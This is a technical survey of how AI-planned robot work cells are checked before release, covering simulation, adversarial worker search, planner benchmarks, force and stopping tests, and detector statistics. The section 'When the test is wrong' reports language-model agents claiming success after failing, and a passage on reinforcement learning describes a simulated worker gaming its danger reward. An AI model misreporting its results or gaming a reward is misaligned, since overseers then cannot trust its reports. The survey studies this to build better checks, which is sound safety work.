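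A digital twin used as a release check must test whether each plan works in the cell as it is now. If someone moves the fixture by 5 cm after commissioning, the twin will approve paths that hit it unless its data are updated to match. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), a dissertation, notes that many industrial sites still lack digital models with the necessary detail.

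*A Model-Based Approach to Automated Digital Twin Generation in Manufacturing* (2025) describes a complete system for checking AI-written plans before release. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since replaced by newer models, each took about thirty seconds to write a production process. The software runs the process in the digital twin and, if the result is good enough, sends the commands to the real machines' controllers, so nobody has to translate the plan after the test. The system was tried on only two cases, too few to estimate how often a bad plan would get through.

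### What simulation caught

In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026), Zhou, Chen and colleagues at Chalmers University in Sweden had a language model write programs for ABB robots and run them in RobotStudio, ABB's simulator. Without reference material, the model wrote five complete programs, but only one had valid content. The others contained mistakes such as instructions that don't exist in ABB's language. When the model had access to the manual and 106 working examples from a vehicle manufacturer, all 21 of its programs passed a structural check. A closer review of ten of these flagged four for faults such as missing tools and excessive speed.

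Simulation then exposed errors that the text checks had missed. In one task, the arm used a suction cup to put boxes on a pallet. The program released each 100 mm box with the tool's reference point 40 mm above the top of the box. When the model reused the same release height for a 200 mm box, the reference point ended up 60 mm inside the box, and the box failed to detach. The software detected this by checking, after the suction went off, whether the box had stopped moving with the tool and was lying near its intended place. The simulator identified the faulty step but probably showed the wrong consequence, because a real tool can't sit inside a solid box. A real arm would presumably have pressed the box into the pallet.

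In another task, the arm had to build pyramids of 14 blocks. The program for low blocks worked on the first attempt. For tall blocks on the other pallet, two attempts failed because some positions were out of reach. The third placed six blocks correctly before a wrist joint exceeded its range, and a later version placed all 14. A rehearsal of a single pick would have missed the wrist error. The gearbox arm could have the same problem if its wrist turned a little further with each bolt, so the rehearsal should cover all six bolts.

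Zhou and colleagues prepared the simulated cell themselves and did not include its safety controller. They report no runs on a physical robot, so their results can't show which errors RobotStudio missed.

Other laboratory studies found that plausible plans often fail because of geometry. *Lang2Manip* (2025) tested a language-model planner in 20 simulated trials with randomly placed objects, and 85% succeeded. Plan errors, such as missing details or steps in an inconsistent order, occurred in 10% of trials. Most failures came from grasps that the arm couldn't reach or from the model's mistakes about positions.

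In *IDfRA* (2025), an AI system designed block structures and planned their assembly, and a simulated arm carried out each plan ten times. The arm built three of the six structures successfully every time and the other three at least seven times. In one failure, the tail block of a giraffe knocked over its neck because the set-up had no collision check. A plan that works seven times in ten will pass three test runs in a row about a third of the time, so a release check needs to repeat the run many times under varied conditions.

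### When the test is wrong

A rehearsal also needs a reliable way to decide whether the plan succeeded. *From Language to Action* (2026) compared language-model agents' reports with the actual state of the simulated world and found that the agents sometimes reported success after failing. The rehearsal should therefore judge success from the simulated state, not from the planner's report. The most successful model in that study, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed both test tasks in every trial but took between 30 and 150 s per request, which at the slow end is longer than the whole gearbox job.

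Conventional checking code also makes mistakes. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examines the code that scores simulated manipulation benchmarks. A *phantom success* is a run that the code passes although the robot didn't follow the instruction. In the gearbox cell, this would happen if the code checked the cover and bolts but not the seal. A *silent failure* is a correct run that the code rejects, as it would if it failed a good gearbox because the shafts were inserted in an unexpected order.

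Developers often test such code with scripted expert runs, which never produce a gearbox without a seal. The study's tool, SimAudit, therefore uses a language model to compare the instruction with the code and build a state in which the two should conflict. SimAudit keeps the case only if images of the simulated scene confirm the error.

The rules of the simulated world can also be incomplete. In *TESS* (2026), a language model wrote the rules for when an action is possible and what it changes. A manual inspection found them accurate in most cases, but they let an agent operate other objects with both hands full, or switch on an unplugged appliance. With a similar gap, the gearbox simulator would let the worker start a bolt while holding the seal in both hands, and the factory would release a plan that no person could follow.

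### Searching for dangerous behaviour

In the tests described so far, the simulated worker follows the plan, though perhaps a little late. Real workers skip steps, reach around barriers and come back for things they have dropped. Simulating every possible deviation is impractical, so Tom Huck and his colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used an algorithm to search for those that cause harm.

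In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021), the simulated worker chose one of 36 combinations of walking and bending every 0.2 s, for eight rounds. That gives about 2.8 trillion sequences for 1.6 seconds of behaviour. The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, arranges the sequences as a tree and gradually favours branches that have led to danger. When it revisits a point s in the tree, it picks the action a with the highest value of

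Q(s,a) + c√(N(s)/N(s,a)),

where Q is the average reward that followed the action so far, N(s) counts visits to the point, N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The square root is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling too soon.

People who had not developed the method designed six robot cells, each with one deliberate flaw. Huck and colleagues then searched each cell ten times, with up to 320 simulated sequences per search, and compared the results with random behaviour.

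| Flaw in the cell | Average sequences needed, tree search | Average sequences needed, random | Searches that missed it, tree search / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening in a barrier too close to the robot's path | 16 | 37 | 0 / 0 |
| Sensor mat doesn't cover the sides | 132 | 203 | 1 / 4 |
| Speed limit safe for arms but not for the head | 83 | 116 | 0 / 1 |
| Robot can't stop in time behind a light curtain | 15 | 29 | 0 / 0 |
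| Scanner stops only one of two robots | 69 | 174 | 0 / 2 |
| Speed limit ignores a heavy workpiece | 25 | 71 | 0 / 0 |

Tree search missed 1 flaw in 60 searches, and random behaviour missed 7. Both methods found the last flaw in the table every time, which resembles the gearbox arm carrying a heavy cover that its controller doesn't account for.

Guidance doesn't always help. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) simulated a worker who fetches parts for a robot while a driverless vehicle takes the finished ones away. Four possible actions at each of six steps give 4,096 sequences. Removing impossible ones, such as putting down a part before picking it up, left 266.

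The search first tried the sequences closest to the normal routine, counting each omitted, added, replaced or swapped action as one error. It then varied the walking speed and where the worker put the part, starting with the sequences that had looked riskiest. With 500 simulation runs, it found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 26.7 for random search. With 300 runs, it found slightly fewer than random search (16.9 compared with 17.2), but the sequences it found involved fewer worker errors on average (2.6 compared with 3.0), so they were arguably more realistic.

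*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) describes a later experiment with a cell much like the gearbox one. A worker puts parts into a housing and presses a button, and a robot then inserts a gearwheel while the worker prepares the cover. A formal model first listed sequences of events that could end in a collision. The simulator then replayed the worker's actions and calculated how the robot would respond, including the time it needs to stop. Combining the model with the simulator found more unsafe sequences than tree search or random search alone, with 500 runs for each method. Random search did better than tree search in this cell, where dangerous sequences were fairly common.

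The formal model and the simulator both identified 44 dangerous behaviours. The simulator found another 11 that the formal model had missed, and did not confirm 39 that the formal model had flagged. The formal model did not include elbows, so it missed that the worker, still bent over the housing, could press the start button with an elbow and be hit on the head by the robot.

An algorithm can also learn a whole strategy for provoking collisions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated worker to collide with a mobile robot that ran its real control code. At first the worker earned reward for every moment of danger, and it learned to score highly without a collision by repeatedly stepping in front of the robot, triggering its emergency stop and stepping back. Huck and colleagues then rewarded only the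 most dangerous moment of each run, and this behaviour disappeared.

With the new reward, the trained worker caused more collisions than random behaviour in 24 of 27 comparisons. It also exposed a gap between the areas that the robot's laser scanners covered. But a worker can cause many collisions by repeating one successful method, and the trained worker found only slightly more kinds of collision than random behaviour did. Summed over the nine test settings, the trained worker scored 62 out of a possible 78, and random behaviour scored 59.

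*Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for the worst results across different kinds of situation. The search fills a grid whose cells are defined by features such as how far apart the objects are, and looks for the worst result in each cell. A neural network predicts the results so that the software simulates only promising cases. In one failure, two objects lay behind the robot and one in front, and the robot moved toward the front one just as the person reached for it.

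None of these methods can prove that a cell is safe, and their success rates were mostly measured on deliberately planted flaws. An AI planner also adds more cases to test, because the danger may depend on the plan as well as on the worker. The simulations of the gearwheel cell and its companion took about 3.6 s per run. At that speed, if the gearbox worker could deviate in 266 ways, testing them all against one new plan would take 16 minutes, which is practical for a new variant but not for a change of plan mid-job. Testing them against all 3,168 plans would take five weeks on one computer.

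### Benchmarks of planners

A factory choosing a planner can also look at benchmarks, which score different models on the same tasks in the same way. One of the most informative for robot work is *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), because it runs the same tasks in simulation and on real arms. The model under test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, controls two arms with two-finger grippers. It receives images from three cameras and the positions of the arms, but no force measurements. It had no examples of the tasks to learn from.

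The 16 household tasks have three levels of difficulty, and Astra tried each task three times in each environment. A run counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal and meets every condition, such as not damaging an orange.

| What the task requires | Example | Success in simulation | Success on real arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping in the right place and aligning | Nesting cups | 66.7% | 80.0% |
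| Controlling force during one grip | Returning a drawer to its position | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Controlling force while changing grip | Unscrewing a nut | 0% | 0% |
| All 16 tasks | | 41.7% | 45.8% |

The tasks are household ones, but factory assembly makes similar physical demands. Inserting a gearbox shaft requires alignment and controlled force, and starting a bolt by hand requires turning it, letting go and gripping it again. Astra never managed to unscrew a nut or a bottle cap, so it is too early to give it the worker's part of the bolting. The results are less relevant to the robot's part, because a powered nutrunner doesn't need to change its grip. An arm with force sensors and a program written for inserting shafts should also do that task better than a general model that relies on images.

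These scores measure dexterity more than judgement. Other benchmarks, including SafeAgentBench and Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series, test whether models recognise physical dangers. Household hazards are a limited guide to factory hazards, because language models have plenty of the general knowledge needed to recognise that metal doesn't belong in a microwave. The overlapping bolting plan is dangerous because of where the worker's fingers are at a particular moment, which a model can fail to work out even if it knows a lot about household hazards.

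Industrial benchmarks test other skills. AssetOpsBench gives agents monitoring and maintenance tasks for industrial equipment, which involve little or no contact with a worker. *PLCWorld* (2026) is closer to the gearbox cell because it runs controller programs written by language models against a simulated plant, where closing the clamp at the wrong moment has a visible effect. A factory would still need tests with its own clamps, parts and workers before relying on a planner that scores well.

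### How closely simulation matches reality

Yu and colleagues' overall results look very similar in simulation and on real arms. Ten of the 16 tasks had the same number of successes in both, and the other six differed by one. But Astra either always succeeded or always failed on the ten matching tasks, so the counts differed on every task where it succeeded only sometimes. Three attempts are too few to tell whether those differences are real, since a task that works half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight. The simulator clearly separated easy tasks from hopeless ones, but the evidence is much weaker for the tasks in between, which a release check has to judge.

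Getting the simulated and real results to agree also took careful work. The researchers weighed the real objects and adjusted the simulated friction until things slid as they did on the table. For the orange and a piece of jelly, they tuned the stiffness by comparing how the real and simulated versions deformed. They didn't measure whether the contact forces matched. Astra failed every jelly task in both environments, but this doesn't show that the simulated jelly was accurate. Astra could fail with a poor model of jelly too.

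The gearbox seal poses the same problem. A simulated seal may bend realistically but take only half the force a real one needs to press flat. Friction also changes during a shift. A dry shaft may stay in the gripper in simulation, while an oily one slips out in the cell. If nobody knows the true friction, the simulation should cover the plausible range, from dry to oily, and the software should release the plan only if it works across that whole range.

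Sensors are another weak point. *Embodied intelligent industrial robotics* found that production-line simulators still model depth cameras and touch sensing poorly. A simulator that gives the planner perfect positions will not reveal problems like the blocked camera views in Kato and colleagues' trials.

Engineers can deliberately add faults to a test. *Tree-Based versus Hybrid Graphical-Textual Model Editors* (2024) describes a cell where mobile robots assemble gearboxes and people help around the edge. The test disturbs the messages from the controller to the arm's joints and checks whether a gripper enters the zones reserved for people. For the bench cell, a similar test could delay the hand sensor's signal by 0.3 s or drop it.

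Human behaviour is harder to calibrate in a simulation than friction. The simulated worker in Huck and colleagues' tree search could bend in five directions, but the model left out gloves, habits and conversation with colleagues. To test whether failures found with a simulated person could happen with a real one, Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of them using a real robot arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. They report that the failures occurred again. Because the person followed a script, the demonstration does not show how often someone would move that way unprompted. Bhatt and colleagues considered these failures so rare that a study would need a very large number of participants to observe them in people acting freely.

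## Measurements on the real machine

The simulation uses a braking time of 0.3 s that someone entered for the gearbox arm, but the real arm's braking time depends on its brakes, load and wiring. Before a worker works beside it, engineers therefore measure how far the arm travels after a stop signal, how hard it presses on a hand, and how long the whole cell takes to react when someone walks in.

### Stopping and reacting

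To measure stopping, an engineer fits the robot arm with its heaviest load, stretches it out and triggers a stop when it reaches its highest speed. The joint sensors record how long the arm takes to stop and how far it travels. The engineer repeats the test and keeps the longest stop, not the average, because the protective separation distance has to be sufficient every time.

This test leaves out the time needed to notice the worker. A test of the whole cell starts when a person or a dummy arm crosses the boundary and ends when the robot stands still. It's easy to start the timer too late. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) describes tests in which one or two people walked into a high-risk zone 20 times. The average stop took less than the 85.8 ms calculated as available before a collision. But the timer started only when the system reported that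 it had detected someone, so the times exclude the camera and image processing. An average also doesn't show the slowest stop, so these results don't support the study's claim that the robot is guaranteed to stop in time.

Capturing and processing images can add a large delay. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports a median processing time of 66 ms on a fast graphics card. The camera takes 25 images a second, so up to 40 ms more can pass before it captures a hand movement. In 106 ms, the gearbox arm and a walking worker get 28 cm closer if they are moving towards each other. The longest delay would be longer than the median, and the paper leaves a guaranteed maximum to future work.

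### Pressing on an artificial hand

In a contact test, the arm strikes an instrument that imitates part of the body. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) uses one with a spring of 75,000 N/m under a damping layer that imitates the back of a hand. The instrument measures up to 500 N with an error of at most 3 N. The force limit for a hand is 280 N during the first half-second and 140 N after that.

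Svarny and colleagues made 934 measurements with two collaborative arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, moving down onto the instrument at 0.20 to 0.40 m/s. Repeating the same impact gave nearly the same force, with a standard deviation below 4 N. Moving the instrument within the workspace changed the force much more, by over 100%. The force was highest close to the robot's base and at low heights above the table. An engineer who tests only an outstretched arm, the obvious choice for measuring stopping distance, would therefore miss the highest force.

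After the impact, the UR10e bounced back, so the 280 N limit applied. The KUKA kept pressing and oscillating, so the 140 N limit applied. The bounce comes from the robot's control software, so an update could change it.

In *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) tested whether the standard's contact formula gives safe speeds for a trapped hand. They calculated the permitted speed for each of four robot arms and measured the force at two positions.

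| Arm | Calculated speed | Force nearer the base | Force farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
| Techman TM5 | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |

Five of the eight forces exceeded 280 N, so the formula was not cautious enough for hands. Against an imitation back, the same speeds gave at most 311 N, far below the limit of 420 N, so the formula was more cautious than necessary for backs.

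This matters for the gearbox arm because its limit of 0.29 m/s for brief contact with a trapped hand was calculated in much the same way, and its effective mass of 12 kg is close to the 11.35 kg assumed for the Techman arm. The limit is a reasonable speed at which to begin testing, but it is not enough to justify releasing the cell.

Individual impacts can exceed a force limit even when the average is below it. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), 60 impacts at 0.40 m/s averaged 98 N with a spread of ±44 N, against a limit of 140 N. If that spread is a standard deviation and the forces followed a normal distribution, about one impact in six would exceed the limit. The study recommends more precise measurements at every point of a task where the arm could trap someone.

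The limits may change as well. Zanella and colleagues describe newer experiments that separate the onset of pain from the most pain a person can tolerate, and give statistical thresholds instead of one fixed number. A factory that keeps the whole force curve, not just the pass result, can compare old measurements with new limits.

### When the planner invents a movement

A conventional release document lists the places where the arm could trap someone and the force measured at each. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find a permissible speed for one position and one body part. For three positions and two body parts, this comes to 5.2 hours, and the work must be repeated whenever the cell changes. They conclude that this makes flexible cells uneconomical.

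Most of the 3,168 gearbox plans would share the same contact points, so they wouldn't each need new measurements. But a planner that also chooses paths can bring the elbow down over the fixture at a point where nobody has measured. Svarny and colleagues don't expect their results to hold for other parts of the arm, other directions of impact or other postures.

The alternative is to measure the limits of a validated envelope instead of a list of movements.

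1. The engineer fixes the space, speeds, loads, tools and postures that the planner may use.
2. For each kind of measurement, the engineer looks for the worst case within those limits. For the gearbox arm, that probably means full stretch for stopping distance and close to the base for contact force.
3. The engineer measures those cases, and enough points around them to show that they really are the worst, then adds a margin.
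4. The robot's safety controller blocks any movement outside the limits, whatever the planner requests.

Svarny and colleagues show how the third step can work. They fitted a formula to impacts at nine positions and three speeds and used it to predict the rest. The formula underestimated the force by at most 3.7% for the UR10e and 9.3% for the KUKA, so they suggest adding 10% to every prediction. Based on the working times Kirschner and colleagues report, measuring nine positions would take about six and a half hours. A factory would get a map of a whole region in little more time than one conventional revalidation takes, though the map would cover only downward impacts with one part of the arm.

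For the fourth step, the UR10e's settings in these tests capped its tool speed at 0.75 m/s, its stopping time at 300 ms and its stopping distance at 0.3 m. Load is harder to enforce because a controller often relies on a value someone has entered. If the planner supplies that value and confuses the cover with a shaft, the controller will apply the wrong limits. The arm should therefore weigh the part while lifting it and stop if the weight doesn't match the entered value.

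The envelope also excludes some harmless movements from the planner's options. An engineer who wants to allow them has to measure a larger envelope.

### A new tool for the gearbox arm

If the factory replaces the 2 kg nutrunner with a 5 kg one that is 10 cm longer, the engineer doesn't have to repeat everything.

| Measurement | Repeat it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping time and distance | Yes | The extra mass sits farther from the shoulder |
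| Force on a trapped hand | Yes | The effective mass rises from 12 to 15 kg |
| Pressure at the tool's edges | Yes | The tool has a different shape |
| Delay between scanner and stop command | No | The scanner, its settings and its wiring are the same |
| Areas that the scanner can't see | Yes | The longer tool may block its view |

If the new braking time is 0.4 s instead of 0.3 s, the protective distance at full speed grows from 1.09 m to 1.30 m. The engineer can enlarge the protective zone, or lower the top speed to 0.8 m/s, which keeps the old distance if the arm slows evenly. For brief contact with a trapped hand, the formula now gives a starting test speed of 0.26 m/s.

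Changes meant to improve safety also need new measurements. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) lists separate permissible speeds for robot arms with no padding, with passive padding and with a touch-sensitive skin. It also lists separate speeds for different ways of wiring that skin to the robot's stop inputs.

Software can help redesign the cell without taking over the decision to release it for use. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, a camera box proposes new zones, which a safety engineer reviews and commissions in the usual way. If the camera misses a worker, the proposal is worse, but the cell's protective stops are unaffected.

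### Testing a camera that recognises people

A few measurements can represent many impacts because similar impacts produce similar forces. At one position, the force at 0.30 m/s will almost certainly lie between the forces at 0.25 and 0.35 m/s. Test results for a learned vision system can't be safely extended to untested cases in this way, because a network that recognises a gloved hand and a half-hidden hand may still miss a gloved hand that is half hidden.

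*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examined pedestrian detectors on driving images and found that they missed people significantly more often when any joint was hidden. The average gap in miss rate was 21.1% for joints of the lower body, 12.2% for the upper body and 4.7% for the head. A typical case was a person behind a low, wide obstacle. All day, the bench hides the gearbox worker's legs in the same way from a camera on the other side. The detectors also did worse with people whose legs were together or whose arms were in a neutral position, as when someone stands still. Detectors trained on factory images may do better, but hidden legs and still workers are good conditions to test first.

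Test methods for other machines suggest further tests. In a position paper on driverless farm machinery, KAN (2025) calls for test dummies to wear everyday clothing and to stand, lie and kneel. DGUV (2026), Germany's statutory accident insurance, has published test principles for person detection systems on mobile machines, valid since 1 February. They define such a system as one that distinguishes people from objects by their form, which changes when a person kneels.

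For the gearbox cell, an engineer might combine four postures, three sets of work clothes, three lighting conditions and four degrees of occlusion, which gives 144 combinations. At 30 reaches each, the test would take 4,320 reaches.

Thumm and colleagues went much further in estimating how often errors cause harm. Their system predicts where each joint of a person will be over the next fraction of a second and draws a sphere around each prediction. The software compares the predictions with the true positions in recordings that the network had not trained on, and enlarges the spheres until they contain 99.99% of the true positions. SARA shield then keeps the robot out of the spheres.

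The team tested the system on a separate set of recordings and collected the predictions that failed. They then replayed those failures in simulation at 265 billion random positions around a moving robot and found four dangerous contacts. Given the rate of failed predictions and 900,000 safety checks an hour, the rate of dangerous failures is below 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 99.999% confidence, just inside level d. When the team relied on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty and did not enlarge the spheres, there were 24,722 dangerous contacts, and the rate of dangerous failures was about 16,000 times the upper limit for level d.

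The result holds only for the conditions of the test. All the test recordings show one person, and the team removed movements faster than 2 m/s. The simulated person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If the gearbox worker is there for 23 minutes an hour and the risk rises in proportion, the bound becomes 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, far outside level d. In a trial with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it, but the paper doesn't give the number of attempts.

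### What certified products claim

Several companies have announced certified products for detecting people near robots. The table uses information from Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* (2026), Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System*, and press releases from Mantis Robotics (2026) and Algorized (2026). SIL 2, a grade from a related family of standards, covers the same range of failure rates as level d.

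| Product | How it detects people | Certified claim | Certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonair ADAR One | Ultrasound | SIL 2 and level d, with fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour | exida |
| Mantis MR-1 robot arm | Range-based sensing built into the arm | Level d for all its safety functions | SGS Fimko |
| Sensory Robotics SR-1 | Light pulses that measure distance | UL certification | UL |
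| Algorized software on a KUKA arm | Radar and an AI model | SIL 2 for the radar sensor | Not named |

In these announcements, no company claims a certificate for a neural network that recognises people in camera images. Algorized advertises an AI model that predicts what a person intends to do, but attributes the SIL 2 certification only to the Texas Instruments radar sensor that supplies its data. Mantis calls its arm "Physical AI", but the detection it describes works by measuring distance.

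Camera systems are at an earlier stage. *PROTECT*, a German project at Fraunhofer IKS, aims to build a prototype that distinguishes people from objects around collaborative robots. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) calls AI perception promising because conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much.

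Sonair's chief executive told Machine Design that the integrator and the local authority make the final decision even when a sensor is certified, as they do with a certified arm (*Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*).

### Three million hours

If a detector misses each reach with probability p, it gets through n independent reaches without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

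p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Even if the camera at the gearbox bench passes all 4,320 test reaches, its miss rate could still be as high as one in 1,440. That bound assumes the test reaches resemble real ones. For any single combination of conditions, such as kneeling in dark overalls under poor light, 30 successes rule out only miss rates above about one in ten.

Failures over time follow the same pattern. If they occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), so T has to be about 3/λ for 95% confidence. For a limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, that again means three million failure-free hours, which a hundred cells running day and night would need almost three and a half years to collect. One failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours, and two raise it to 6.3 million. Retraining the network creates a different detector, so hours collected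 before retraining no longer count in full.

Engineers have long used zero-failure tests for expensive equipment that they can afford to test only a few times. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites a claim that 14 trials may show 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The formula above requires 22, so the figure of 14 must depend on further assumptions.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Ten hours of video at 25 images a second yields 900,000 images, but they are not independent if they all show the same worker in the same shirt. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a long run without failures may prove little unless the assessor has other evidence that the inputs were not all easy. Thumm and colleagues reduce their sample size because consecutive predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses. This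 corrects for overlap within the recordings, but not for having only one test subject.

### What a second sensor adds

The failure rate behind a performance level covers random hardware faults, such as a burnt-out component or a sticking relay, and not how often learned software misses a hand. Engineers can estimate how often hardware faults occur from experience with similar parts, and self-tests can find many of them. When a network misses a hand, nothing has broken, so the self-test finds no fault, and every copy of the network will miss the hand in the same image. A second identical camera beside the first protects against a broken lens, but not against a glove that the network doesn't recognise.

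Thumm and colleagues call their bound necessary but not sufficient for level d. Their system has only one channel, and the standard also requires measures against software errors. A 2026 draft of IEC 62998-1, a standard for sensors that protect people, also sets requirements for systematic capability and dependability, according to iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026).

Adding a different kind of sensor helps more. The earlier camera misses one reach in 10,000 at 30 reaches an hour, and it could be paired with an ultrasonic sensor that has the same miss rate. If their misses are independent and each double miss is dangerous, dangerous misses would occur at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within level d. But a housing that hides the hand from the camera may also block the ultrasound. If the ultrasonic sensor misses one in a hundred of the reaches that the camera misses, the rate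 is 30 times the limit for level d.

To meet the limit, the second sensor has to catch all but one in 3,000 of the camera's misses. Showing this takes about 9,000 camera misses, all caught by the second sensor. In normal work, that many misses would take 90 million reaches, so testers have to provoke them with gloves, glare and obstacles, and then argue that the provoked misses resemble those in an ordinary shift.

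A structured safety argument sets out that reasoning by dividing the claim that the cell is safe into smaller claims and attaching evidence to each. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) applies this approach to learned software. For the gearbox cell, the smaller claims would include that the second sensor catches what the camera misses, that the arm stops in 0.3 s with the permitted loads, and that the controller blocks every movement outside the envelope. A reviewer can use the argument to find claims that lack evidence, although the argument produces no new evidence itself. If the factory later buys different gloves, the engineer can trace which claims depended on the old ones and repeat only the tests that support them.

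## Experiments on whether workers understand and correct the machine's plans

Knowing where the gearbox arm is going affects what a worker does, though not the distance the arm needs to stop. A worker who expects the arm to fetch the cover keeps out of its way, while one who expects it to wait may reach into its path. Even without a screen or a light, the worker has one clue to where the arm is going from how it moves.

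### Movement as a signal

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) calls motion *functional* if it reaches the goal without hitting anything. Motion is also *predictable* if it matches what a person who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if a person who doesn't know the goal can infer the goal from it quickly and confidently.

A predictable path can be hard to read. Suppose the two gearbox shafts lie 50 cm in front of the gripper, one 10 cm to the left of centre and the other 10 cm to the right, and the worker has to insert whichever one the arm leaves. If the arm takes the right-hand shaft, a straight path is the one to expect, but at first it looks much like a path to the other shaft. Dragan and colleagues model the observer's guess as

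P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)),

where C is the cost of the path so far, V_G is the lowest cost of reaching goal G from a given point, S is the start and Q is the current position. A goal becomes less likely the further out of its way the arm would have gone to reach it.

They calculate cost from squared speeds, but this example uses distance in centimetres, which is easier to work out by hand. A quarter of the way along the straight path, the gripper is 38.2 cm from the right-hand shaft and 39.5 cm from the left-hand one, so the model gives the right-hand shaft a probability of 78%. If the arm swings out to the right first and is 7.5 cm from the centre line at the same depth, the distances are 37.6 and 41.4 cm and the probability is 98%. This path is only 1.2 cm longer overall. A legible planner looks for paths that make this probability high, especially near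 the beginning.

In the experiment, 18 people prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients. Everyone worked with all three kinds of motion, and every movement took the same time. In the order used for the main comparison, the possible cups stood close together.

Legible motion cut the time participants needed to identify the cup by 33% compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. Legible motion made no difference when the cups were far apart. The gain in total task time was not statistically significant, partly because some participants guessed correctly and then looked back at the robot to make sure. Participants also felt no safer with legible motion. Functional motion did worst, but the researchers had deliberately chosen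 the least legible functional path from a small set.

One participant noticed that the cups came in the same order each time and needed hardly any time even with functional motion. Workers beside a conventional robot learn its sequence in much the same way, and Dragan and colleagues suggest that functional motion may be enough for repetitive factory tasks. If a planner changes the order, workers can't rely on what they have learned, so legible motion becomes more useful. But legible motion also needs room for the arm to swing, which a bench full of housings and bolts may not offer. *Through the Clutter* (2024) points out that the tasks where collaboration would be useful don't usually take place in scenes as tidy as those used in tests.

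### Showing the next movement

A display can show a robot arm's planned path before the arm moves. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this helps people catch bad movements. Thirty-two novices judged whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 movements in three ways: watching the real arm with a stop button in hand, viewing a model of the planned path on a monitor, and seeing the path through a headset that overlaid it on the real table.

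| Measure | Stop button | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Time per judgement | Not comparable | 19.4 s | 12.0 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 37.1 | 42.3 | 35.4 |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell colliding movements from harmless ones, regardless of how readily they press the button. It is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of colliding movements they rejected, F is the share of harmless movements they rejected, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Someone who rejects every movement has a perfect H but a d′ of zero, because F is equally high.

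The headset did significantly better than the monitor on every measure in the table. The monitor was not significantly more accurate than the stop button. Everyone used the stop button first, so practice may explain part of the headset's lead over it, but the order of the headset and monitor alternated. The time saving was 38%. The paper's figure of 62% comes from dividing the seconds saved by the shorter time instead of the longer one.

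Even with the headset, people were wrong about one movement in four. They also had nothing else to do, whereas the gearbox worker has bolts to start. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) tested a headset in a busier setting. Thirty people walked through a cluttered room and solved word puzzles at stations that a four-legged robot had found. The study compared the headset with a phone app that showed the same information, including the robot's path for the next 4.5 m. At three points, the researchers froze the task, blanked the display and asked participants what was around them, what it meant and what would happen next.

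The headset helped people notice the robot, but it did not help them understand or anticipate what the robot was doing, or improve their awareness of the room at any level. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people with the headset looked less at the map but shifted that attention to the virtual arrows and markers. A gearbox worker with a headset might likewise follow the drawn path of the robot arm and overlook a spanner left in the housing.

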